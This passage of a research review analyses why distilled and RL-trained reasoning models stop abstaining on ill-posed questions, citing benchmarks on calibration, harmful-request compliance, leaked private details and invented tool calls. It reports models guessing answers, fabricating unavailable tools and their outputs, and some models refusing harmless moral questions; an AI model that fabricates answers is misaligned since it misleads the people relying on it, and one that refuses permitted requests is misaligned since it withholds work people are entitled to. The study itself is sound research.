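ManagerBench doesn't measure abstention. Every scenario requires a choice between options A and B, and a reply that chooses neither counts as a failure to avoid harm. The benchmarks of harmful requests can't show whether students inherit a tendency to decline, because the altered teachers and the originals complied with those requests about equally often, so there was no difference to pass on.

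Copying can't explain some of the changes on those benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 34.1% of requests before distillation and 48.9% after learning from the original Qwen3-32B's solutions, even though that teacher fulfilled only 29.1%. The other two students' rates fell after training on the same set, from 68.0% to 57.7% for Ministral-8B and from 32.7% to 24.6% for Granite.

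Harm avoidance also sometimes moved away from the teacher's rate. Distillation from Mistral-Small lowered the student Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 35.3% of scenarios to 26.6%, even though the original Mistral-Small avoided harm in 36.8%.

Safety refusals are only indirect evidence about guessing, but these figures show that fine-tuning on correct solutions can make a model less likely to decline requests, even when its teacher declines more often. On Fan and colleagues' mismatched word problems, s1.1 also abstained less than R1.

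### Students that repeat the confidence they were shown

Evidence for copying is stronger when the behaviour appears openly in the training text. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, had reasoning models answer factual questions and state their confidence from 1 to 100. They replaced those numbers with estimates from other sources, left the answers and the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of the edited traces. The teacher in this experiment is the source of the new numbers, since the rest of the text comes from the model's own reasoning version.

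One source of confidence numbers for training students was a linear probe on the reasoning model's activations just before it answered. The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on three sets of questions unlike the training set. Qwen3-14B's original error was 0.542. A student trained on the original confidence numbers kept almost all of the overconfidence, with an error of 0.522. Another student was trained with the same loss, and replacing only the confidence numbers with the probe's removed most of the overconfidence, reducing the error to 0.129. Both students answered about 28% of the questions correctly.

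Students also learned the errors in their labels. One student's confidence labels were based on how often the model gave the same answer across several attempts. On 13.4% of questions, that frequency was far below the probe's estimate. It understated the true accuracy on those questions by 0.38 on average, and the student reproduced the understatement.

However, more accurate labels sometimes produced worse students. Confidence labels based on measured accuracy for each training question were closer to the truth than the probe's labels. But the student trained on them had an error of 0.227 on the unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.113 for the student trained on the probe's labels with the same weighted loss. Xi and colleagues suggest that a student learns a label more easily when the label reflects information already in the model's activations. If so, a student would learn when its teacher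 abstains only if it could recognize the questions that prompt abstention.

These experiments used factual questions and explicit numbers, so they are a good analogy for a training set in which the teacher visibly guesses or abstains on ill-posed questions. We can learn less from them about a training set with only correct answers to solvable problems, where the student never sees how the teacher responds to an ill-posed question. If the student still inherits a habit of guessing, it must do so through subtler differences in the solutions, as happened with harm avoidance in Tang and Yen's experiment. The evidence that students inherit visible guessing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they inherit a hidden tendency to guess, and no controlled experiment has tested either with ill-posed questions.

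### A direct test of inheritance

Song and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on solvable problems alone and one on a mix with 10% unanswerable problems. The two models would make a useful pair of teachers because they share a starting model, an RL algorithm and most of their training problems, but their abstention rates on UMWP differ by 77 points. For comparison, Tang and Yen's Qwen3 teachers differed by 31 points in harm avoidance.

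Both teachers would answer the same questions for two training sets. The first would contain only solvable problems that both teachers had answered correctly, with solutions of similar length, to test whether students pick up a teacher's tendency to guess or abstain without seeing examples of it. The second would replace a tenth of those problems with ill-posed ones and keep whatever each teacher wrote, to test whether students copy the guesses and abstentions they see.

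The students should include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has the same starting model as the teachers, and an instruct model from another family. Both need to abstain fairly often before training so that any loss can be measured. Another control would fine-tune each student on its own correct solutions to the solvable problems. If that alone reduced abstention, some of the loss would come from training on text that always gives an answer, regardless of its source.

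Each training set should also include several sampled responses per question. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, analyse the usual practice of keeping one response per question. In linear regression, if the teacher's outputs have random noise with variance σ_T² and X is the matrix of training inputs, the student's fitted parameters have variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}_S) = \sigma_T^2\,(X^\top X)^{-1}.$$

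Students trained on separate samples from a noisy teacher will differ from one another, and averaging k responses reduces the noise in proportion to 1/k. Cui and Pei also report that training on single responses makes each student's outputs less varied than the teacher's. If a teacher abstains in three of ten attempts at a question, the one response used for training might be a guess, and the student could learn to guess every time.

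Sampling variation matters more in a small set like Fan and colleagues'. If each R1 response had an independent 6% chance of abstaining, a new set of fifty would contain no abstentions about 5% of the time and six or more about 8% of the time. Random seeds add further variation. Tang and Yen found that changing only the seed could shift a student's harm avoidance by 4 to 9 points, so a small difference in abstention between two single runs would be weak evidence of a real difference.

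The test should measure abstention on both ill-posed and solvable questions. If τ were well above 0 on the solvable set, students would be inheriting a tendency not shown in their training examples. If it were near 0 there but high on the mixed set, they would mainly be copying visible responses, and the developers' choice of questions would matter as much as their choice of teacher. If all students lost similar amounts of abstention whichever teacher they had, the main cause would be the fine-tuning. Each of Tang and Yen's students took less than two hours to train on one GPU, so the experiment would be practical with models of that size, although long reasoning traces would require more compute.

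## How traces of correct answers can teach a student to guess

A student can stop abstaining without copying its teacher's guesses. Developers mostly train on questions that have answers, and many apply correctness filtering, which keeps only the traces whose final answer matches a reference answer. The student then sees few or no abstentions, even if its teacher would often abstain on ill-posed questions. If this selection causes the loss of abstention, using a more cautious teacher wouldn't prevent it.

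### DeepSeek's 800,000 samples

The distillation data for the R1-Distill models is mostly mathematics and code. The table shows the counts from *DeepSeek-R1* and each domain's share of all tokens, calculated from those counts.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 55.9 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36.4 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.2 |
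| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.7 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 5.9 |

For each question in the first four domains, DeepSeek sampled several responses and kept only those judged correct. It used rules to check some responses. For others, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 compared the response with the reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. There was no label for a faulty question, so a response that pointed out a missing condition would be marked incorrect if the reference answer was a number.

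An abstention could survive if it was the reference answer, as in a multiple-choice question with the option "cannot be determined". In DeepSeek's RL data, all of the science questions and some of the logic questions were multiple-choice, but those two domains make up only 2.5% of the samples here.

Filtering can also make an ill-posed question teach a student to guess. Suppose a problem lost a condition when someone copied it from a website, but kept its reference answer of 12. The teacher points out the missing condition in nine of ten responses, on average, and guesses 12 in the other. The filter keeps only the guesses, because they match the reference answer. If the teacher responds ten times, there is a 65% chance that at least one guess gets through. DeepSeek doesn't report how many faulty questions its pool contained.

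DeepSeek took some of the general samples from V3's own training data and prompted V3 to write a chain of thought for certain tasks. "I don't know" replies could remain in these samples because many of the requests have no reference answer to match. The paper doesn't say how often they did. Even if such replies were common, the general samples contain only 6% of the tokens, so they contribute only 6% of the terms in the distillation loss, which is a sum over tokens.

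In the mathematics trace that DeepSeek prints as an example, the model finds the solution n = 12 and then considers whether it is the only one. It concludes that it is, partly because, according to the question, the solution is unique. That is reasonable for a question someone has already checked. If many traces rely on the question in this way, the student gets little practice in testing whether a question has an answer at all.

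### The 1,000 questions of s1 and s1.1

Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly competition mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write a trace for each. They dropped questions on which the software returned an error, then those with formatting problems, which left 51,581. The formatting problems included references to images that didn't exist, so this step removed some accidental missing-premise questions.

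Next they removed every question that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered correctly, which left 24,496. They later trained the 32B model. To fill most of the final set, they repeatedly picked a subject area at random and then a question within it, strongly favoring long traces. The question with the longest trace in an area was twice as likely to be picked as the one with the second-longest.

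Both steps would favour any ill-posed questions still in the pool. If a chat model abstains on such a question or guesses wrong, its response doesn't match the reference, so the question counts as difficult. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models also tend to write more when a premise is missing, although they didn't test Gemini's reasoning model. If 1% of the 51,581 questions had a hidden flaw and the chat models matched the reference on none of them, flawed questions would make up 2.1% of the 24,496. The preference for long traces could raise their share further.

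The team required a correct answer from Gemini for 384 questions from sources they trusted, but not for the other 616. They wanted to capture the process of reasoning and accepted that some answers would be wrong. Another language model, Claude, judged 53.6% of the final 1,000 traces correct. If those included all 384 traces from the trusted sources, only about a quarter of the other 616 were judged correct.

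DeepSeek-R1 wrote new traces for the same 1,000 questions to train s1.1, and Claude judged 63.0% of the traces correct. Because the questions had reference answers, any abstention by R1 would normally be among the other 370 traces, but Muennighoff and colleagues don't report whether there were any. Most of the 370 probably end in a wrong answer or a flawed proof, so s1.1 may have learned from several hundred examples of its teacher answering incorrectly rather than abstaining.

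Correctness filtering therefore can't explain why s1.1 abstains so much less than its starting model. The choice of questions could still explain it, because nearly all of them came from exams, competitions and puzzles, which are written to have answers.

One of the Gemini traces printed in the paper contains a small example of the habit. The question, from a doctoral qualifying exam in statistics, introduces two random variables, Y₀ and Z₀, in its first sentence. The trace later includes a remark that Y₀ is undefined, then an assumption that both variables are given, and then more work. The assumption happens to be right, but training on this text makes the same sequence more likely in answers to other questions. s1 was trained on this trace, and s1.1 was trained on the R1 trace that replaced it.

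### The gradient on the option to abstain

Consider a point where a response must either abstain or answer, and treat the choice as a softmax over two scores. Let a be the student's probability of abstaining, and let y be 1 if the training trace abstains and 0 if it answers. The gradient of the distillation loss on the abstain score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{\text{abstain}}} = a - y.$$

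If the student would abstain with probability 0.3 and the trace answers, the gradient for the abstain score is 0.3. Training moves against the gradient, so the abstain score falls and the answer score rises by the same amount. If each update changes each score by the full size of its gradient, the probability of abstaining drops from 30% to 19%, then to 14% and 11%. The updates get smaller as abstention becomes rarer, but they always lower its probability.

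Unlike a correctness reward, the formula doesn't depend on whether the student could have solved the question. With a correctness reward, as the GRPO example showed, a group with no correct response gives no signal. The next table compares the push each method gives to the log-odds of answering, for a student that abstains 30% of the time. The last column uses Che and colleagues' gradient.

| Chance that the student's answer is right (%) | Push from a trace that answers | Push from a correctness reward |
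|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.0021 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The absolute sizes in the two columns aren't comparable, because the methods use different learning rates and numbers of updates. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which strengthens the updates on hard problems. But on problems far beyond the student's ability, distillation has its full effect while RL has almost none. The s1 questions are an example, since the student had failed at least most of them before training.

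#### What the filter does to a cautious teacher

With several traces for each question, the average gradient is a − ȳ, where ȳ is the share of traces that abstain. Suppose a is 0.3 and the teacher abstains on 40% of its attempts at a hard but solvable question. Without a filter, the average gradient is 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1, and training makes the student abstain more. Correctness filtering removes the abstentions, so ȳ is 0 and the gradient returns to 0.3. Two teachers with very different abstention rates would then have the same effect on the student's choice.

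A single unfiltered trace also loses most of this information, a problem Cui and Pei raised about keeping one response per question. Zhan and colleagues derive a similar property for a related loss that compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for whole responses. The gradient of that loss on a word absent from the sampled text doesn't depend on the teacher's probability for that word. Training on the teacher's full probabilities at each position would keep the information, but R1-Distill and s1.1 were trained on text alone.

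#### A small push, many times over

A push of 0.3 may be unrealistic for ordinary training questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined only 1.9% of the solvable competition problems in Fan and colleagues' test, which would make the push about 0.02. The model may decline more of the harder s1 questions, but a single choice at the end of each response seems too weak to explain a large loss of abstention.

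Long traces give a model more chances to abstain than short replies do. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of giving up in each paragraph. Over a two-paragraph reply, it would abstain about 2% of the time, close to the chat model's rate. Over 80 paragraphs, it would abstain 55% of the time. A student trained on long traces therefore has to become much less likely to give up at each step, or it would often give up on solvable problems. At 0.1% per paragraph, it would abstain about 8% of the time over 80 paragraphs. If the student applies this lower rate to ill-posed questions too, it will usually keep working on them until it has a number. These rates are illustrative, but they show how imitating persistence on solvable problems could reduce abstention even if none of the traces contain a guess.

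An experiment on s1 shows that imitation can change how readily a model commits to an answer. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one version on samples cut off at 4,096 tokens. The cutoff truncated 74% of the samples, so the answer was often missing. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, this version wrote 20,721 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 30%. A version trained on complete samples wrote 6,984 tokens per problem and solved 50%. The researchers attribute the difference to complete samples giving the model more practice in moving from reasoning to an answer, which makes an answer more probable at every point. They didn't measure abstention, so it is unclear whether the second version would also have answered more ill-posed questions.

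### When the teacher can answer and the student can't

A gap in ability between teacher and student could make the loss of abstention worse. Suppose that both models should ideally answer only when they are likely to be right. R1 was right on 63% of the s1 questions, so it made sense for R1 to answer often. The student had failed most or all of the same questions, so it should often have abstained. But the traces contain only R1's answers and don't show how likely R1 was to be right, so the student learns to answer even when it is likely to be wrong.

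The gradient is also largest where the gap does the most harm. If the student abstains mainly on questions it can't solve, its abstention probability might be 0.02 on an easy question and 0.3 on a hard one. One hard example then pushes against abstention as strongly as fifteen easy ones. Selecting for difficulty, as s1 did, would concentrate the training on the questions where the student had reason to abstain. This might help explain how 1,000 examples could do so much damage.

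#### Facts that a model never learned

The argument predates reasoning models and first concerned factual knowledge. If a model is trained on answers containing facts it hasn't already learned, it may learn to state things without the knowledge to support them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) call this a common conjecture and cite, among others, a 2021 piece by Gao and a 2023 lecture by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

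They tested it on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with short factual questions such as where a town is located. To find out which answers the model could already produce, they asked it each question with ten different sets of four examples, and each time took its most probable answer and 16 random samples. The model never produced the correct answer to 36% of the questions, and they classed these facts as unknown. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

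The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and became less accurate on other questions as it did so. A linear fit described the results well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and the two N terms count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer correctly. The predicted accuracy is 44.2% for a model that has learned all of a training set of only known facts, and 36.4% if half the facts were unknown.

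The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, it correctly answered just 55.8% of the questions it had originally got right every time. A copy trained only on well-known facts still answered 98.4% of them correctly. Stopping after 5 to 10 passes avoided most of the harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of the unknown facts.

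Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, so their main results don't show how often a model would have abstained. The timing also fits distillation poorly, because DeepSeek trained its students for two or three passes over the data and the s1 team for five, and unknown facts did little harm that early in training. But a student might learn to give an answer long before it learns the particular answers.

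*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) is more relevant to abstention. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model gives unknown questions the kind of response that unknown examples had in its training data. If those examples had definite answers, the model makes up a definite answer. Training examples that pair unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" should therefore teach it to abstain. A student may treat ill-posed questions like unknown ones if neither suggests an answer, although ill-posed questions aren't unknown in the same sense.

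The 2025 paper also describes work by Sun and colleagues (2025), in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. This can produce wrong answers even if the model hasn't learned a general habit of answering.

#### From facts to reasoning

Unlike a bare fact, a reasoning trace shows how to reach the answer, so the student may learn to solve the problem. This narrows the ability gap between student and teacher. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, while s1.1 solved 56.7% and R1 solved 79.8%. On solvable problems like these, much of the student's extra readiness to answer is justified. The ability-gap argument applies most strongly to problems the student still cannot solve after training.

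A teacher can instead score the student's own text, so that the student trains only on reasoning it can produce, but Zhan and colleagues found that these scores can be misleading. For each question, they compared the student's correct and incorrect attempts by how far the student's probabilities for the text differed from the teacher's. This measure favoured the incorrect attempts on 22% to 39% of mathematics questions, depending on the models and test, and on as many as 66% of questions in the graduate-level SuperGPQA set. The measure adds up differences over all the tokens, so the length of an attempt also affects it. Still, if a teacher's scores often favour wrong attempts at solvable problems, they may not be a reliable guide to when a student should stop and abstain.

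In the same study, teacher and student differed less in mathematics than in open-ended writing, with an average difference per token of 0.1 to 0.2 compared with 0.6 to 1.1. The researchers infer that the useful information in a mathematical trace is concentrated at a few points where the reasoning could branch. The choice to abstain may be one of these points.

### Checking the predictions

If data selection causes the loss, adding abstentions to the training text should reverse it. Consistent with this, models that Jha and colleagues and Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on examples of "I don't know" abstained more. Wei and colleagues' model also became too cautious, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding only partly, because the model declined grade-school problems that shouldn't have been unfamiliar. Neither Jha's team nor Wei's used long traces from a stronger model.

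Correctness filtering seems to play a weaker role. Fan and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B abstained more than s1.1 on three of their four question sets, even though R1-Distill's reasoning data went through a strict filter and most of s1.1's data did not. If filtering were the main cause, R1-Distill should have abstained less. Its general samples or its different starting model could explain the result, so the comparison doesn't rule out filtering as a contributing cause.

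If the ability gap matters, distillation should reduce abstention less in stronger students. In Liu and colleagues' test, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained more often than the 7B version trained on the same samples. But the 7B model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, and the 14B model from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B. Without the abstention rates of these two starting models, the comparison doesn't show whether the student's strength caused the difference.

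Comparing s1 with s1.1 would nearly isolate the teacher's effect. They share a starting model, training procedure and set of 1,000 questions, but Gemini wrote the traces for s1 and R1 wrote those for s1.1. If the choice of questions causes the loss of abstention, both should have lost about the same amount. If students copy their teachers, the losses should differ to the extent that Gemini and R1 do. Both s1 and s1.1 are public, but Fan and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues tested only s1.1. Tang and Yen's results already count against the strongest version of the selection argument, in which the teacher makes no difference, because their students learned different attitudes to harm from correct solutions to the same questions.

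Wei and colleagues' other supervised runs are the clearest evidence that imitation can remove abstention without a teacher that guesses. But the reference answers included facts that the models didn't know, so the runs can't show whether the ability gap or the absence of abstentions in the training data caused the loss. The control proposed earlier, fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions, would come closer to separating these causes because it leaves almost no ability gap.

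## Distillation, reinforcement learning and their combination on other tests

Several studies directly compare distillation, RL and their combination, but mostly on outcomes other than abstention, such as factual accuracy, toxicity, privacy and tool use. They give some idea of which method changes a model's behaviour more. One also raises a third possible cause of lost abstention, the written reasoning that both methods teach.

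### Factual accuracy by route

Yao and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models on two sets of factual questions and compared each model with a related one without reasoning. One set was SimpleQA, which has 4,326 hard questions that its developers collected to elicit wrong answers from GPT-4. The other was 17,944 easier questions from TriviaQA. The models had to answer from memory. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

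| Route | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | +4.7 | +2.2 |
| | Qwen3-32B | +0.9 | +4.0 |
| | GLM-Z1-9B | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| | GLM-Z1-32B | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | −3.1 | −29.9 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | +0.6 | −20.1 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +0.1 | −5.7 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −2.3 | −1.1 |
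| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3.3 | −16.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | −5.0 | +1.1 |
| | Qwen3-14B | −2.6 | +1.7 |

All four models with both kinds of training improved on both sets. Averaged over the two sets, the distilled models' scores fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points and the RL-only models' scores by 4.7 to 16.5. Yao and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of training tends to reduce hallucination, while using either alone tends to increase it.

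However, the four gains come from loose comparisons. The team compared R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3, because the base model was too expensive to run, and GLM-Z1-9B with an instruct model it wasn't trained from. The two Qwen3-32B results come from the same weights with reasoning switched on and off, so that gain shows the effect of writing out reasoning, not of any training stage. Only GLM-Z1-32B was compared with a base model.

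A broader objection comes from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a review of 312 papers and developers' reports. They point out that data, rewards and optimisers vary together across the 12 models, so "RL-only" describes a whole recipe and not a single cause. To show that better reasoning comes at the cost of factual reliability, they require a comparison in which one specified change produces

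$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F < -\delta_F.$$

ΔR is the change in reasoning ability, ΔF is the change in factual reliability, and the two δ terms are margins fixed in advance. For a training experiment, both models must start from the same base and share all other training choices. The reviewers checked 58 sources and none passed, even under looser rules on margins and on reporting uncertainty. This leaves the trade-off unproven but doesn't rule out harm.

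Starting models also vary, but two of the 12 models share one. DAPO-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both began as the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 64.1% of TriviaQA and 9.7% of SimpleQA correctly. The RL-only model scored 58.5% and 5.9%, and the distilled model 63.0% and 7.4%. In this pair, RL reduced accuracy more than distillation did, but the distilled model had an advantage because DeepSeek's 800,000 samples included some factual questions, while RL-only projects mostly train on formal problems such as mathematics.

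Even a clean result of this kind would be weak evidence about abstention, because accuracy counts an abstention and a false answer the same. A model that stopped guessing would also lose points. Some of the lost accuracy came from responses with no answer. Yao and colleagues had a language model check wrong answers for loops in which the trace keeps rewording one flawed idea, sometimes until it reaches the length limit. Such loops appeared in 14.7% to 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and in 9.7% to 17.9% of a distilled model's, compared with under 6% for GLM-Z1-32B.

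#### Calibration and hidden states

Calibration is more relevant to abstention, because declining at the right time requires some estimate of when an answer is likely to be wrong. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The table gives each model's calibration error on this measure.

| Model | Route | Reference model | Reasoning model |
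|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | Supervised, then RL | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation only | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation only | 0.110 | 0.183 |

The increase for the RL-only model lies between the increases for the two distilled models, so these figures don't rank the two routes.

The team also looked for uncertainty inside the models by training a probe to predict, from a model's activations at the end of a question, whether it would answer correctly. They report that the probe's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and from 63.2% to 47.2% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but rose for two models trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning. They infer that either method alone removes some information about uncertainty.

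The published numbers can't support that inference. Nine of the ten probe accuracies exactly match the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA, which suggests that someone copied the wrong column. The lowest figure, 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, makes no sense as a probe result. That model gets 84.5% of the questions wrong, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would be correct about that often. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, which still distinguished right answers from wrong ones after GRPO, are better evidence on this point.

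### Six measures of trustworthiness

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with instruct models of the same size. It sorts the reasoning models into three groups: supervised fine-tuning (s1.1 models), distillation (R1-Distill models) and GRPO. The s1.1 and R1-Distill models both learned from a stronger model's traces, so the audit compares two kinds of trace distillation with a group of models that the paper labels RL-trained.

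The table gives group averages in percent. The GRPO figure for leaks is calculated from the results for single models.

| Measure | Instruct | s1.1 | R1-Distill | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral prompt | 17.7 | 41.9 | 20.3 | 31.4 |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral prompt | 4.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 14.4 |
| Correct moral judgments | 59.1 | 25.7 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 32.0 | 15.8 |
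| Private details leaked despite examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | 5.1 | 14.0 |
| Refusals on events after training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 8.2 | 16.7 |

The s1.1 models did worst on toxicity, moral judgment and privacy, and the GRPO models produced the most stereotypes. R1-Distill leaked less private information than the instruct models. For safety, the sixth dimension, the paper reports results only for the distilled models, whose score for resisting harmful requests fell from 80% to 20%. Models within a group also differed widely, which the averages don't show. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was about half as toxic as the instruct model of its size, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B was more than twice as toxic as its instruct counterpart.

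#### Questions about later events

The last row of the table comes closest to testing abstention on ill-posed questions. Its questions are about news from August to December 2025, after every model's training data ended, so a model should usually decline to answer. Kini and colleagues compare each group with the average of all five instruct models. The next table compares each model with its own counterpart, which is fairer. The figures are refusal rates in percent.

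| Reasoning model | Instruct counterpart | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.1 | 13.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.5 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.4 | 0.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.0 | 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 29.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 15.7 | 12.2 |
| s1.1-1.5B | 29.1 | 57.4 |
| s1.1-7B | 16.5 | 90.4 |
| s1.1-14B | 24.4 | 84.4 |

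All four R1-Distill models abstained less than their counterparts, by 18.6 points on average. The three GRPO models abstained 3.5 points less on average, though one of them abstained more. At face value, distillation from R1 reduced abstention far more than RL did.

However, the GRPO group doesn't isolate RL from distillation. DeepScaleR-1.5B was trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an already distilled model. The other two are versions of Qwen3-4B, and Yao and colleagues class Qwen3 models of that size as distilled.

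DeepScaleR allows a comparison before and after RL because it was trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The percentages fit a test of 230 questions, of which the instruct model declined 67, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 31 and DeepScaleR 32. RL after distillation therefore changed the count by one. Tülu 3's final RL stage had a similarly small effect on *AbstentionBench*. But R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already answered most of the 230 questions, so RL had less abstention to remove. DeepSeek also built R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from a mathematics model rather than the instruct model in the comparison, so distillation may not account for the whole drop from 67 to 31.

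The s1.1 results are the opposite of those of Fan and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that s1.1-32B abstained much less than its starting model. The smaller s1.1 models don't seem to have become good at judging when to abstain. They also refused to answer 59% to 85% of questions from 2023, which their training data should have covered, and never gave an exactly matching answer to a question from either year.

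Some of these refusals may be a scoring artefact. On short, harmless moral questions, s1.1-1.5B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 0% when the prompt included five worked examples. A cautious model would be unlikely to change so completely, so s1.1-1.5B probably hadn't replied in the required format until the examples showed it how. That explanation fits the 7B and 14B versions less well, because their refusal rates rose with the examples.

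### Invented tools, with and without written reasoning

*The Reasoning Trap* tests models on two tasks. In the first, the model has no tools but gets a request that requires one, such as a request for the current time in Park Forest Village. Many of these requests name the tool to use, so they resemble questions with a false premise. The right response is to say that the tool isn't available. Inventing a tool and its output is much like inventing a missing number. In the second task, the model has a tool that can't do the job, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Each task covers 296 tools, and a language model judges the responses.

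The most informative experiment used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use problems. One had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. Both had the same training data, reward function, optimiser and settings. The table shows how often each model used an invented or unsuitable tool, in percent, and its score on the training task.

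| Model | No tools available | Only an unsuitable tool | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| RL without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| RL with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

With no tools available, RL alone raised the rate by 6.6 points, while RL with written reasoning raised it by 55.4. The researchers conclude that the reasoning step contributes more to the damage than RL does.

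This suggests a third possible cause of lost abstention. Training, by whichever method, could teach a model to write long traces, and those traces could lead it to answer. This could happen in at least two ways. First, a model that writes more while responding has more chances to come up with a substitute for whatever is missing. Second, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage during training, so when a tool call succeeds, the update reinforces both the call and the preceding reasoning for making it. That reasoning may carry over to new requests more easily than a particular call does.

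The experiment can't separate these two effects, because the model trained with written reasoning also wrote it during the test. Comparing Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off isolates the effect of writing it during the test. With no tools available, switching reasoning on raised the rate of invented tools from 4.1% to 5.4% for the 8B model and from 5.1% to 8.8% for the 32B model, which is only 4 and 11 more responses out of 296. With an unsuitable tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% for the 8B model but only from 46.6% to 50.7% for the 32B model. Writing more while responding therefore seems to explain only part of the 55-point rise, and training on the written reasoning probably explains more. The *AbstentionBench* token-budget result is also consistent with writing more while responding having some effect.

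The two RL runs also differed in how much the model learned. The score rose by 0.06 without written reasoning and by 0.23 with it, so part of the extra damage could come from more effective training. The researchers saved checkpoints during training with written reasoning, so they could test one that scored about 0.28. If that checkpoint invented tools about 41% of the time, the amount of learning would explain the difference, whereas a much higher rate would make the written reasoning the more likely cause.

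This experiment comes unusually close to meeting the standard that Yu and colleagues set. It makes one specified change from a common starting model, and ability rises while reliability falls. But it measures invented tools, not factual reliability, and the table gives no uncertainty ranges.

*The Reasoning Trap* also tested two distilled models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B invented tools 74.3% of the time, against 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so 96.3% of the time, against 62.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neither distilled model was trained from the instruct model it is compared with. The increase for the Qwen model is smaller than the increase after RL with written reasoning, but the RL run trained the model to call tools and the test required it not to call any, while DeepSeek's distillation traces were mostly mathematics and code.

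If written reasoning is an important cause of lost abstention, some earlier comparisons of distillation and RL partly measured how much reasoning each had taught. On *AbstentionBench*, the two distilled models had learned to write long traces, while Tülu 3's traces were still fairly short after its RL stage, so the gap between them could come from trace length as well as from distillation.

However, Wei and colleagues' fine-tuned models stopped abstaining without long reasoning, so it isn't necessary for the loss. It isn't always sufficient either, as o1's abstention rates show.

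### Does RL forget less?

An argument sometimes called RL's razor implies that RL should preserve abstention better than distillation. Many models could solve the same new problems. RL's on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model, because it makes some of the model's existing responses more likely and others less likely. Distillation trains the model to reproduce another model's wording, however different that is from its own. If a model forgets other skills and habits in proportion to how far it moves from its starting point, it should forget less under RL.

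The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. Suppose that the starting model π₀ answers a question correctly with probability p. The closest model that always answers correctly keeps π₀'s correct responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its distance from π₀ is

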